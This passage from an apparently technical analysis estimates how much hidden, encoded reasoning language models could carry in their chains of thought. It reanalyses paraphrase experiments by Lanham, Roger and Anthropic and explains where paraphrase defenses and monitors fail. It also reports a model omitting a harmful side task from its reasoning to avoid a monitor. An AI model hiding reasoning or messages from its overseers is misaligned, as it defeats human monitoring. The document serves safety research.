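Trace length also affects the two rates differently. If dependent problems are harder than average and take 8,000 tokens, 100 hidden bits give a rate of 0.0125 bits per token on those problems instead of 0.05. The bound on the average does not change as long as T is the average over all traces. A researcher can avoid confusion by reporting the share of problems and the bits per problem separately, for example "at most 13% of problems, assuming no more than 100 bits in each".

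### The entropy of the text as a ceiling

The text's own entropy limits B, because the information a text carries about anything else cannot exceed it. McAllester and Stratos (2018) use this inequality in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. The crudest ceiling treats every token in the vocabulary as equally likely, so a trace of L tokens from a vocabulary of V can carry at most L × log₂ V bits, the form given in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025). That paper puts the length of free-form reasoning traces at about 2,000 to 7,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the ceiling is 16.6 bits per token, or between 33,000 and 116,000 bits per trace.

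Only gibberish could reach that ceiling, because most tokens in ordinary text are fairly predictable. In *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning*, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt estimated the entropy of ordinary answers by summing a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's uncertainty at each token.

| Questions | Entropy per answer | Average length | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
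| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 521 bits | 807 characters | 2.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 783 bits | 1,274 characters | 2.5 |

The last column is calculated from the other two at four characters per token. At 2.6 bits per token, a 2,000-token trace has a ceiling of about 5,200 bits. Using this ceiling for B avoids having to guess a value, but it raises the bound on the average rate to 0.13 × 2.6, or 0.34 bits per token. That is about 50 times the bound for B = 100, and too high to be reassuring.

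The actual capacity for hidden content is smaller, because much of the entropy comes from choices any reader can see, such as which step to take first. But the ceiling of 2.6 bits applies only if the encoded text still looks like an ordinary sample. A code that makes the text visibly strange could exceed it, up to the limit set by the vocabulary. The figures also come from one model released in 2023, and other models may write more or less predictably.

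The entropy must be that of ordinary text, not of repeated runs of the tested model on one problem. Without random sampling, a model produces the same trace for a given problem every time, so the entropy of the trace given the problem is zero. But that trace can still store a value that the model computed earlier and uses later.

### Planted messages

A more direct way to measure capacity is to hide known messages and count how many survive paraphrasing. Roger and Greenblatt did this in 2023 with models that are now old.

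1. They drew a random string of bits and had an encoder hide it in the answer to a question. They used 254 questions from AQuA and 256 from AlpacaEval.
2. GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answer.
3. A decoder that knew the code tried to recover the string from the paraphrase.
4. They compared the recovered string with the original and converted the success rate into bits.

The encoders and decoders were programs that could call language models any number of times. This probably made them more capable than a language model of the time hiding its own reasoning, so the test would tend to overestimate capacity.

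For messages of n bits, of which the decoder recovers a share f perfectly, the estimated capacity per answer is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

Before decoding, the uncertainty about the message is n bits. The two subtracted terms are the uncertainty that remains afterwards about whether the decoded message is right and, if not, which of the other 2ⁿ − 1 messages was the original. If the decoder recovers 10% of 30-bit messages, C is 2.5 bits. For long messages, C is roughly f × n.

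The formula treats every imperfect recovery as a complete failure, so it can greatly underestimate the capacity. A decoder that always gets 29 of 30 bits right never recovers a message perfectly, so the formula estimates zero capacity. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimators. One measures the error rate of each bit separately, and the other counts how many bits are wrong in each message. The table shows all three estimates for two invented channels with 30-bit messages and unlimited data.

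| Channel | Perfect recovery only | Each bit separately | Number of wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect 10% of the time, otherwise random | 2.5 bits | 0.2 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Always one wrong bit, in a random position | 0 bits | 23.7 bits | 25.1 bits |

The choice of estimator made little difference on their actual data. Paraphrasing almost always reduced the capacity to less than 2 bits per answer, which they summarise as at most about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At four characters per token, a kilobyte is about 250 tokens, so the rate is at most roughly 0.012 bits per token, or about half a percent of the entropy ceiling.

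That headline figure comes from a setup in which the paraphraser saw the question and kept only what was relevant to it, and in which answers that looked abnormal counted against the encoder. Lanham and colleagues' paraphraser did not see the question, so the figure may not apply to their experiment. Rewording hardly affected the quality of the AQuA answers, but on AlpacaEval it lowered the answers' win rate against a reference, as judged by GPT-4, by 8%.

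### Later evidence on the 2023 figure

Anwar and colleagues planted one-bit signals in loan summaries, and some survived paraphrasing completely. This is consistent with the 2023 measurement, which allowed up to 2 bits per answer, but one bit was enough to decide each loan application.

The two signals that best resisted both paraphrasing prompts were in the content of the summaries, not their wording. A paraphraser that preserves meaning preserves such a signal by design, so a better paraphraser of the same kind would not remove it. The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte applies to particular codes and a particular paraphraser, and is not a limit on what current models could hide.

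Roger and Greenblatt warned that, during long training runs, advanced models might discover codes that human designers would miss.

### Sampling error in a capacity estimate

The capacity might not be zero even if the decoder recovers no messages. With no perfect recoveries in 254 trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.2% for f. For 30-bit messages, the formula then gives a limit of 0.26 bits per answer. GPT-4's answers on AQuA averaged 1,120 characters, so the limit would be about 0.0009 bits per token.

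Estimates above zero are also uncertain. Recovering 20 of 254 messages gives a capacity of 2.0 bits, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 3.0 (calculated from the formula and an interval for f). The interval accounts only for chance in the number of perfect recoveries and excludes any information in partly recovered messages.

They also apply only to the decoder used, and a better decoder might recover more from the same text. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (2026) makes the same point about using a neural network to estimate leaked information. The estimate is a lower bound, so a value near zero does not show that the leak is small. In the paper's example, a network that always outputs zero gives an estimate of zero for a channel that carries 8 bits.

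The length of the decoder's reasoning can also affect the result. When Anwar and colleagues let the Sentinel, their trusted reader, reason for longer about coded coin-flip traces, it worked out the code more often and the steganographic gap shrank. Measuring capacity with a decoder that reasons only briefly would give too low a figure.

### Bias from small samples

Estimators that count partial recovery can overestimate the information in the channel. The simplest one counts how often each original message occurs with each decoded message, then puts these frequencies into the formula for mutual information. Even if the decoder is guessing, some pairs will occur more often than others by chance, and the estimator treats this as information. Estimated mutual information can never be negative, so these errors do not cancel out.

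With k₁ possible original messages, k₂ possible decoded messages and n trials, the average excess is approximately

(k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits

*Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2018) corrects for this bias when estimating how much confidential data a program leaks. For 16 possible messages and 254 trials, the formula gives a bias of 0.64 bits per answer for a channel that carries no information. The actual bias would be about 0.75 bits, because the formula is a poor approximation when most of the 256 possible pairs occur once or not at all. With 10,000 trials, the bias falls to about 0.02 bits.

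Long messages make this estimator useless. In 254 trials with random 30-bit messages, the messages would almost certainly all be different. If the decoded messages were also all different, the estimate would be log₂ 254, or 8.0 bits, whether the decoder was perfect or guessed at random.

Roger and Greenblatt avoided this by making assumptions about how the channel fails, but the estimator that counts wrong bits was still somewhat biased. It gave a capacity of 0.1 bits on 256 random 30-bit messages. That is small compared with 2 bits per answer, but over 250 tokens it comes to 0.0004 bits per token, more than half of the 0.0007 that the rate formula gave for B = 10.

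*Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (2024), which measures how well websites can tell browsers apart, derives the sample size needed to estimate mutual information to within one bit with 95% confidence. The required sample is three times the number of possible pairs of values, with a minimum of 30,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, so an experiment with few possible messages may need far fewer trials. Still, an error of one bit would be half the capacity that Roger and Greenblatt reported.

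Small samples also limit how much information a researcher can prove is present. McAllester and Stratos show that no method that works for every distribution can reliably certify more than 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples (a nat is 1.44 bits). For 254 samples, this is about 23 bits. The limit arises because a sample of 254 texts would contain almost no repeats whether it came from a pool of ten million or an unlimited pool.

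This limit does not apply to planted messages, because the researcher knows how they were drawn. If the decoder recovered all 254 messages of 30 bits, the capacity would be at least 29.5 bits with 95% confidence. The limit does apply to a code that arose in training, because nobody has a list of the messages.

A practical design uses a small set of possible messages and many trials. The researcher can estimate the remaining bias by shuffling the decoded messages between questions and repeating the calculation, because any information measured after the shuffle is spurious.

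### Low rates over long traces

What a model can do with a hidden channel depends on the total number of bits as well as the rate. At 0.012 bits per token, a 2,000-token trace could carry 24 bits, enough to store two numbers below 1,000 or pick one item from a list of 16 million. A 7,000-token trace could carry 84 bits, and an agent's 100,000 tokens could carry 1,200. Zero recoveries in 254 trials still allow 0.0009 bits per token, which would add up to about 90 bits over 100,000 tokens.

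Roger and Greenblatt proposed paraphrasing a long chain of thought at several points, so that little hidden information passes each one. If their rate held, paraphrasing every 2,000 tokens would let 24 bits through each time, while paraphrasing every 100 tokens would let through about one. Between these points, the model can still use the original wording, so only the much higher entropy ceiling limits the hidden information there.

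Infrequent paraphrasing can miss hidden intermediate steps. Suppose a model computes ten hidden values over 1,500 tokens, each from the one before, and then states in plain words that the total is 408. A paraphraser then rewords the whole passage, which erases all ten values but keeps the total because it is part of the visible meaning. The model continues from 408 to the correct answer, so the accuracy gap is zero.

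In this case the paraphrase destroyed every hidden bit without reducing the accuracy those bits supplied. A test with planted messages would show complete removal, while the removal fraction r in the rate formula is zero. The researcher therefore has to measure r by how much the paraphrase reduces accuracy, using tasks where the model uses the hidden values in the same way as in the main experiment and the rewording occurs at the same points.

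Paraphrasing after every step would expose the hidden calculation, because the model would lose the first value before it could compute the second. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* notes that this takes extra compute, since the model must reprocess the text after each paraphrase. The train-on-paraphrases design should be less likely to miss the hidden calculation. Its paraphrased training traces would state the total without the hidden steps, so the copy trained on them would have to find the total for each new problem by itself.

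## What the published no-difference results can rule out

The main published paraphrase experiments are the 2023 one by Lanham and colleagues, Fabien Roger's 2025 experiment on an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's tests of three later Claude models. All found similar accuracy with and without paraphrasing. None sets an equivalence margin or describes a positive control. They report at most an error bar for each accuracy, not an interval for the difference between accuracies.

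Readers can still estimate an interval from the size of each experiment. Dividing the interval's upper end by the removal fraction r gives the largest hidden contribution to accuracy that the result does not rule out, provided that harm and help cancel out. The intervals and hidden contributions below are calculated this way, and the researchers did not report them. The hidden contributions assume r = 0.2, Roger's guess at a lower limit, unless another value is given.

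### Eight tasks with little to lose

The model's accuracy gain from writing a trace varied greatly across Lanham and colleagues' eight multiple-choice tasks. The last column shows how large the accuracy gap would be if encoded reasoning produced the whole gain and the paraphrase removed a fifth of it.

| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Uplift | Gap at r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
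| AQuA | 28% | 43% | 15.3 points | 3.1 points |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 63% | 4.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 3.8 points | 0.8 points |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 84% | 2.7 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge | 88% | 90% | 2.3 points | 0.5 points |
| LogiQA | 42% | 43% | 1.0 point | 0.2 points |
| ARC Easy | 96% | 96% | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
| HellaSwag | 71% | 66% | −4.7 points | none |

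AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, is the only benchmark where paraphrasing could lower accuracy much. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, it would lower accuracy by less than 1 point even if all the useful reasoning were encoded. Detecting a drop that small with one trace per problem and a discordance rate of 10% would take about 10,000 problems. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the right ending for a text, writing a trace made the model less accurate. Encoded reasoning could still have helped if the visible reasoning did more harm, but the uplift gives no evidence that encoded reasoning helped.

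On some tasks the model hardly used its traces. Lanham and colleagues also cut traces short and asked for an immediate answer. The complete trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and both ARC tasks, which consist of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, ranked second to AQuA on their measure of how much answers depend on the trace, although the traces raised accuracy by only 1 point. The traces must have turned about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. On a task like that, accuracy is a poor test for encoded reasoning, and the rate of changed answers is more informative.

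The paper does not state how many problems it used per task. It says that accuracy after paraphrasing "closely matches" the original for almost all tasks, but it does not name the exceptions. If AQuA is one of them, the experiment loses most of its value.

Suppose it was not, and the measured gap on AQuA was zero. With 100 traces for each of the 254 questions in the standard AQuA test set, random sampling of answers would give a 95% interval of at most about ±0.9 points. If the effect of rewording on the success rate also varied across problems, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would be ±1.5. Encoded reasoning could then account for up to 4 of the 15 points of uplift in the first case and up to 8 in the second. The experiment could therefore rule out that encoded reasoning supplied most of the benefit on AQuA, but not that it supplied a quarter.

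In an appendix, Lanham and colleagues report how often the model reached its original answer after part of the trace had been paraphrased. They expected that if the wording carried a code, paraphrasing more of the trace would destroy more of the code, and the rate of matching answers would stay flat or fall. But the rate rose smoothly on most tasks, because a longer paraphrase contains more of the original reasoning and leaves less for the model to write again. The slight exceptions were six-sentence traces on AQuA and LogiQA, where the curve was flatter over the early sentences.

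The paper dismisses the exceptions because accuracy did not fall, but this is a weak reason because hidden content can influence answers without changing accuracy. AQuA is also the task where a code would have mattered most. But there is also an innocent explanation. When AQuA traces were cut short, the model rarely gave its final answer until the last two sentences. If the early sentences do little to settle the answer, faithful rewordings of them will also do little, and the curve will be flat with or without a code.

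The result is also weak evidence about current models. The 175-billion-parameter model had been fine-tuned as a chat assistant, and its traces averaged four sentences. A model trained at length with reinforcement learning on hard problems, writing thousands of tokens for each, has had far more opportunity to develop a code.

### A 1.4-point gap on 1,500 problems

Roger's experiment comes closer to that case. He took 10,000 mathematics traces that had led to correct answers, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them, and fine-tuned copies of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model on the original and paraphrased versions. He tested the copies on 1,500 problems from MATH. When a reader asked about the variance, he put the standard error of each accuracy at about 1 point. His reply did not state the accuracy gap, but he estimated that five times the gap would be about 7 points, which implies a gap of about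 1.4 points.

If the two accuracies were independent, the gap would have a standard error of √2 ≈ 1.4 points and a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.2. Five times the upper end is 21 points. Roger's figure of 7 points is the best estimate under his assumptions, but the data are also compatible with a hidden contribution of 21. Even then, visible reasoning would account for more than half of the total uplift, which exceeds 50 points.

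The independent calculation overstates the noise because, as Roger pointed out, every copy answered the same questions, so some of the noise cancels. But it also leaves some noise out, since his standard error does not include variation between fine-tuning runs. The table shows how much each matters.

| Assumption | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval | Five times the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
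| Independent samples | 1.4 points | −1.4 to 4.2 | 21 points |
| Paired, ψ = 20% | 1.2 points | −0.9 to 3.7 | 18 points |
| Paired, ψ = 10% | 0.8 points | −0.2 to 3.0 | 15 points |
| Paired, ψ = 10%, run standard deviation 0.5 | 1.1 points | −0.7 to 3.5 | 18 points |
| Paired, ψ = 10%, run standard deviation 1 | 1.6 points | −1.8 to 4.6 | 23 points |

Pairing and run variation roughly offset each other, so 21 points is a reasonable summary. In the worst combination, with independent samples and a run standard deviation of 1 point, the interval would reach 5.3 points. Roger's experiment could not then exclude a gap of about 5 points, the size he had said would worry him a lot on a future model.

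Ruling out smaller effects would take many more problems. To show that the hidden contribution is below 10 points at r = 0.2, an experiment has to rule out a gap of 2 points. If the true gap is 1.4 points, a non-inferiority test would need about 17,000 problems at a discordance rate of 10%, even with no variation between runs.

Roger also tried a second kind of paraphrase, using a slightly different prompt and splitting each trace into several chunks. These paraphrases were less consistent in style, and the copies trained on them scored slightly lower. He thought the difference was probably real because it appeared with several base models. A less consistent style might break more of the links between wording and reasoning, which would raise r, or it might just be harder to learn. The comparison is also confounded because he had not removed the chunked paraphrases whose length had changed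 a lot.

He repeated the comparison with four weaker base models and again found little difference between original and paraphrased traces. These results are weaker evidence than the main one, because all four models scored much lower than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet copies. A copy that scores well below the source model may have failed to learn a code, along with much else. Under the limit given earlier for this design, E ≤ shortfall + Δ/r, a shortfall of 20 points allows a hidden contribution of up to 20 points even if the gap is zero.

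Two baselines support the claim that the uplift was large. Roger trained one copy of the model to answer after an empty trace and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, and both did badly. The model therefore needed the content of its traces, not just more tokens to compute with.

The traces came from runs with a fairly generous thinking budget. Roger thought his results mostly ruled out the view that, because English is an inefficient way to write down a calculation, even mild pressure on length would produce a lot of hidden reasoning. A tight budget would give a model more reason to compress its reasoning into a code, and he agreed that this was worth testing.

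### Sixteen answers to each problem

Anthropic adopted Roger's procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and has since applied it to at least two more models.

| Model | Transcripts | Paraphraser | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4 with a new prompt | AIME 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9,000 | The same as for Opus 4.6 | Internal mathematics benchmark |

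In each test, the copies gave 16 answers to every problem, and a chart shows their accuracies with 95% error bars. The accompanying text describes the two copies' performance as very similar, so the calculations here take the measured gap to be zero.

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so sixteen answers to each make 480 answers per copy. If the average p(1 − p), the variance of a single answer, is 0.1, the gap has a standard error of 2.0 points and a 95% interval of ±4.0. At r = 0.2, this interval leaves open a hidden contribution of 20 points, about as large as the one Roger's experiment leaves open. If the copies solve nearly every problem nearly every time, the average variance might be only 0.03, and the interval would shrink to ±2.2 points.

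The separate error bars in the charts are a poor guide to the uncertainty of the gap. If the bars treat the 30 problems as a sample from a larger pool, they have to include the variation in difficulty between problems. At 80% accuracy and with the same answer variance, each bar would extend about 9 points in either direction. Most of that uncertainty cancels out of the gap when both copies attempt the same problems, so a measured gap of 6 points would be significant even though the two bars overlapped for about two thirds of their length. Bars that cover only the sampling of answers are much shorter, but they don't include the uncertainty about how the results would differ on other problems.

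Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview does not give the size of the internal benchmark, so the next table shows several sizes. It again assumes 16 answers per problem, an answer variance of 0.1 and a measured gap of zero. Each cell gives the upper end of the 95% interval and, in brackets, the hidden contribution that it does not rule out.

| Problems | No run variation | Run standard deviation 0.5 | Run standard deviation 1 |
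|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.0 points (20) | 4.2 points (21) | 4.9 points (24) |
| 100 | 2.2 points (11) | 2.6 points (13) | 3.5 points (18) |
| 500 | 1.0 point (5) | 1.7 points (8) | 2.9 points (15) |

With 30 problems, most of the uncertainty comes from answer sampling. With 500, it comes mainly from variation between fine-tuning runs, since each test compares just two copies. A convincing test is feasible. It would need five copies per arm and 500 problems to have an 80% chance of ruling out a hidden contribution of 5 points at r = 0.2, assuming the true gap is zero and the run standard deviation is 0.5. With only the 30 AIME problems, it would need 29 copies per arm, and the conclusion would apply only to those problems.

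The three results support each other to some extent. If the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 tests have independent errors, their average gap has an interval of about ±2.8 points instead of ±4.0. But averaging doesn't correct for a paraphraser that leaves a code intact, because that failure would affect every test in the same direction.

### How thorough the paraphrasers were

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed the prompt so that the paraphraser would repeat large chunks of the original less often than Roger's had. This implies that Roger's paraphraser sometimes copied long passages unchanged, which would leave any hidden content in them intact. The Opus 4.5 test used the same paraphraser model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. If half of each trace were copied word for word and the hidden content were spread evenly, even a perfect rewording of the other half would remove only about half of the hidden content. The two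 later tests are therefore probably more sensitive, though by an unknown amount.

Anthropic's first conclusion in the system card is that information the paraphrase did not preserve made no meaningful contribution to performance. This concerns r × E, the part of the hidden contribution that the paraphrase removes, and a small gap supports it. The second conclusion is that most of the information the model uses on mathematics is likely to be understandable to humans. This concerns E, and it follows only if the paraphrase would have erased most of a hidden code, which Anthropic assumes without testing. In the equivalent sentence for Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote "very likely" rather than "likely".

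Experiments with planted codes show how much depends on this assumption. Anwar and colleagues measured removal fractions between 0 and 1 for six signals in loan summaries. The table applies some of those values to the 4.2-point upper end from Roger's experiment. Using the AIME tests instead would give nearly the same figures.

| Removal fraction | Hidden contribution left open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points |
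| 0.32 | 13 points |
| 0.2 | 21 points |
| 0.08 | 52 points |
| 0 | No limit |

The experiment is strong evidence that encoded reasoning is unimportant if r = 1, but at r = 0.08 it is compatible with encoded reasoning supplying roughly all of the uplift. The 0.08 figure comes from signals planted in loan summaries, so it is not a prediction for Claude. However, the published Claude tests don't show which value of r in the table applies to them.

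Researchers working with smaller models have run some of the missing controls. Liu and colleagues checked their paraphrase score on models they had trained to use a code, but this does not show whether ordinary reasoning models have codes of their own. The Claude tests used models of real interest but an unvalidated procedure.

### Which version of the model was tested

Each of Anthropic's three tests used traces from a checkpoint late in training rather than from the finished model. Anthropic expects the final model to give similar results, because most of the reinforcement learning was already done and a code would probably emerge gradually.

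This is a reasonable general expectation, but a training error slightly complicates it for Opus 4.6. Anthropic tries not to let rewards depend on what a model writes in its reasoning. A technical error made them do so in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly late in training and all in conversations where a simulated user asked for long reports on topics related to misuse. Pressure on the content of the reasoning is a suspected cause of encoded reasoning. A large effect is unlikely because so few episodes were affected, but a test on mathematics traces from before the end of training is poorly suited to detecting one.

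Anthropic also reports that the copy trained on the Opus 4.5 checkpoint's original traces was slightly less accurate than the checkpoint itself. It suggests the cause may be the training data, which kept only the final boxed answer from the part of the response that users see. That may well be right, but the copy may instead have failed to learn something useful in the traces, possibly including a code, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations. With 30 problems, the drop in accuracy would also be uncertain by several points, which adds directly to the limit on E.

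### From a null result to a safety argument

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the paraphrase test in its argument that the model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. One step in that argument is the claim that the model cannot do sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about a topic without legibly mentioning that topic in its trace.

The report describes the paraphrase result more strongly than the system card does. It says the test demonstrates that the model does not use its reasoning text in ways humans cannot read, at least in mathematics, but an interval that allows a gap of several points cannot demonstrate this. The report also says the test replaced the model's thinking with a paraphrase and found its mathematical ability unharmed. That describes the reword-and-continue design, but in the actual test, the model that might have learned a code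 was never given a paraphrase.

*Claude Opus 4.6*, an outside commentary by thezvi, summarises the same test as suggesting that nothing lost in the paraphrasing was important in training. That is a fair reading if a loss of 3 or 4 points would be unimportant. Whether such a loss would be unimportant depends on r, as the table of removal fractions shows.

Anthropic argues that mathematics is among the heavily trained subjects that should benefit most from encoded reasoning, so the absence of such reasoning in mathematics is a good sign for other subjects. Roger similarly chose mathematics because it has a large uplift and developers do a lot of reinforcement learning on it. Mathematics is a sensible place to look if models develop codes because English is slow and wordy.

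The argument is weaker for codes that arise for other reasons. Training that penalises a model for certain thoughts gives it an incentive to disguise them, but that incentive is absent when the model factors a polynomial. If a model uses a code only when it has something to conceal, a set of mathematics problems cannot contain many examples of it. Roger accepted that traces from models trained against a monitor would be more interesting to study in this respect.

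Anthropic also expects, "without direct evidence", that Opus 4.6 does not generally put encoded content in its output. It considers the model unlikely to pass complex plans to other copies of itself through a channel with a high bit rate. The rate formula gives some support for a low average rate in mathematics. With a 4-point upper limit, r = 0.2, no more than 100 hidden bits per problem and traces of 10,000 tokens, the average is at most 0.002 bits per token. But a message to another copy would not help the model solve the problem, so erasing it would not change accuracy.

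Paraphrase experiments do not detect two other routes to hidden reasoning. The first is computation that needs extra tokens but not their content, which a paraphrase of similar length preserves. Lanham and colleagues found no gain when they replaced traces with rows of dots, and Roger's counting model did badly. However, Opus 4.6 gets a limited benefit from meaningless filler such as a repeated "1 2 3". Anthropic considers this a smaller risk because such computation has to run almost entirely in parallel and cannot build one step on another.

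The second is leaving things out. Anthropic reports that in a test where models had to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Opus 4.6 referred to the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. Paraphrasing cannot remove a thought that was never in the trace. Anthropic warns that, for Mythos Preview too, a likely absence of encoded content does not mean that the model always writes down what a monitor would need to know.

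The results also do not automatically apply to newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes the reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than before, with more jargon. Jargon is not a code, and a paraphraser can put it into plainer words, but the earlier tests began from the observation that the traces looked like ordinary language. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models tested at controlling the content of its own reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

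### The results side by side

The table compares the experiments on the same basis. Where the text describes a result only in words, the table assumes a measured gap of zero. It also assumes 254 problems for AQuA and 100 for the internal benchmark. The AQuA interval allows for rewording to affect some problems more than others. The other intervals leave out variation between fine-tuning runs, so they are probably too narrow. The hidden contribution is the upper end of the interval divided by 0.2.

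| Model and test | Problems | Reported uncertainty | Measured gap | 95% interval | Hidden contribution left open | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175-billion-parameter model, AQuA (2023) | 254 (assumed) | None in the text | 0 (assumed) | −1.5 to 1.5 | 8 points | 15 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet checkpoint, MATH (2025) | 1,500 | Standard error of about 1 point per accuracy | 1.4 points | −1.4 to 4.2 | 21 points | Above 50 points |
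| Claude Opus 4.5, AIME 2025 (2025) | 30 | 95% error bar per accuracy | 0 (assumed) | −4.0 to 4.0 | 20 points | Not given with the test |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AIME 2025 (2026) | 30 | 95% error bar per accuracy | 0 (assumed) | −4.0 to 4.0 | 20 points | Not given with the test |
| Claude Mythos Preview, internal benchmark (2026) | 100 (assumed) | 95% error bar per accuracy | 0 (assumed) | −2.2 to 2.2 | 11 points | Not given with the test |
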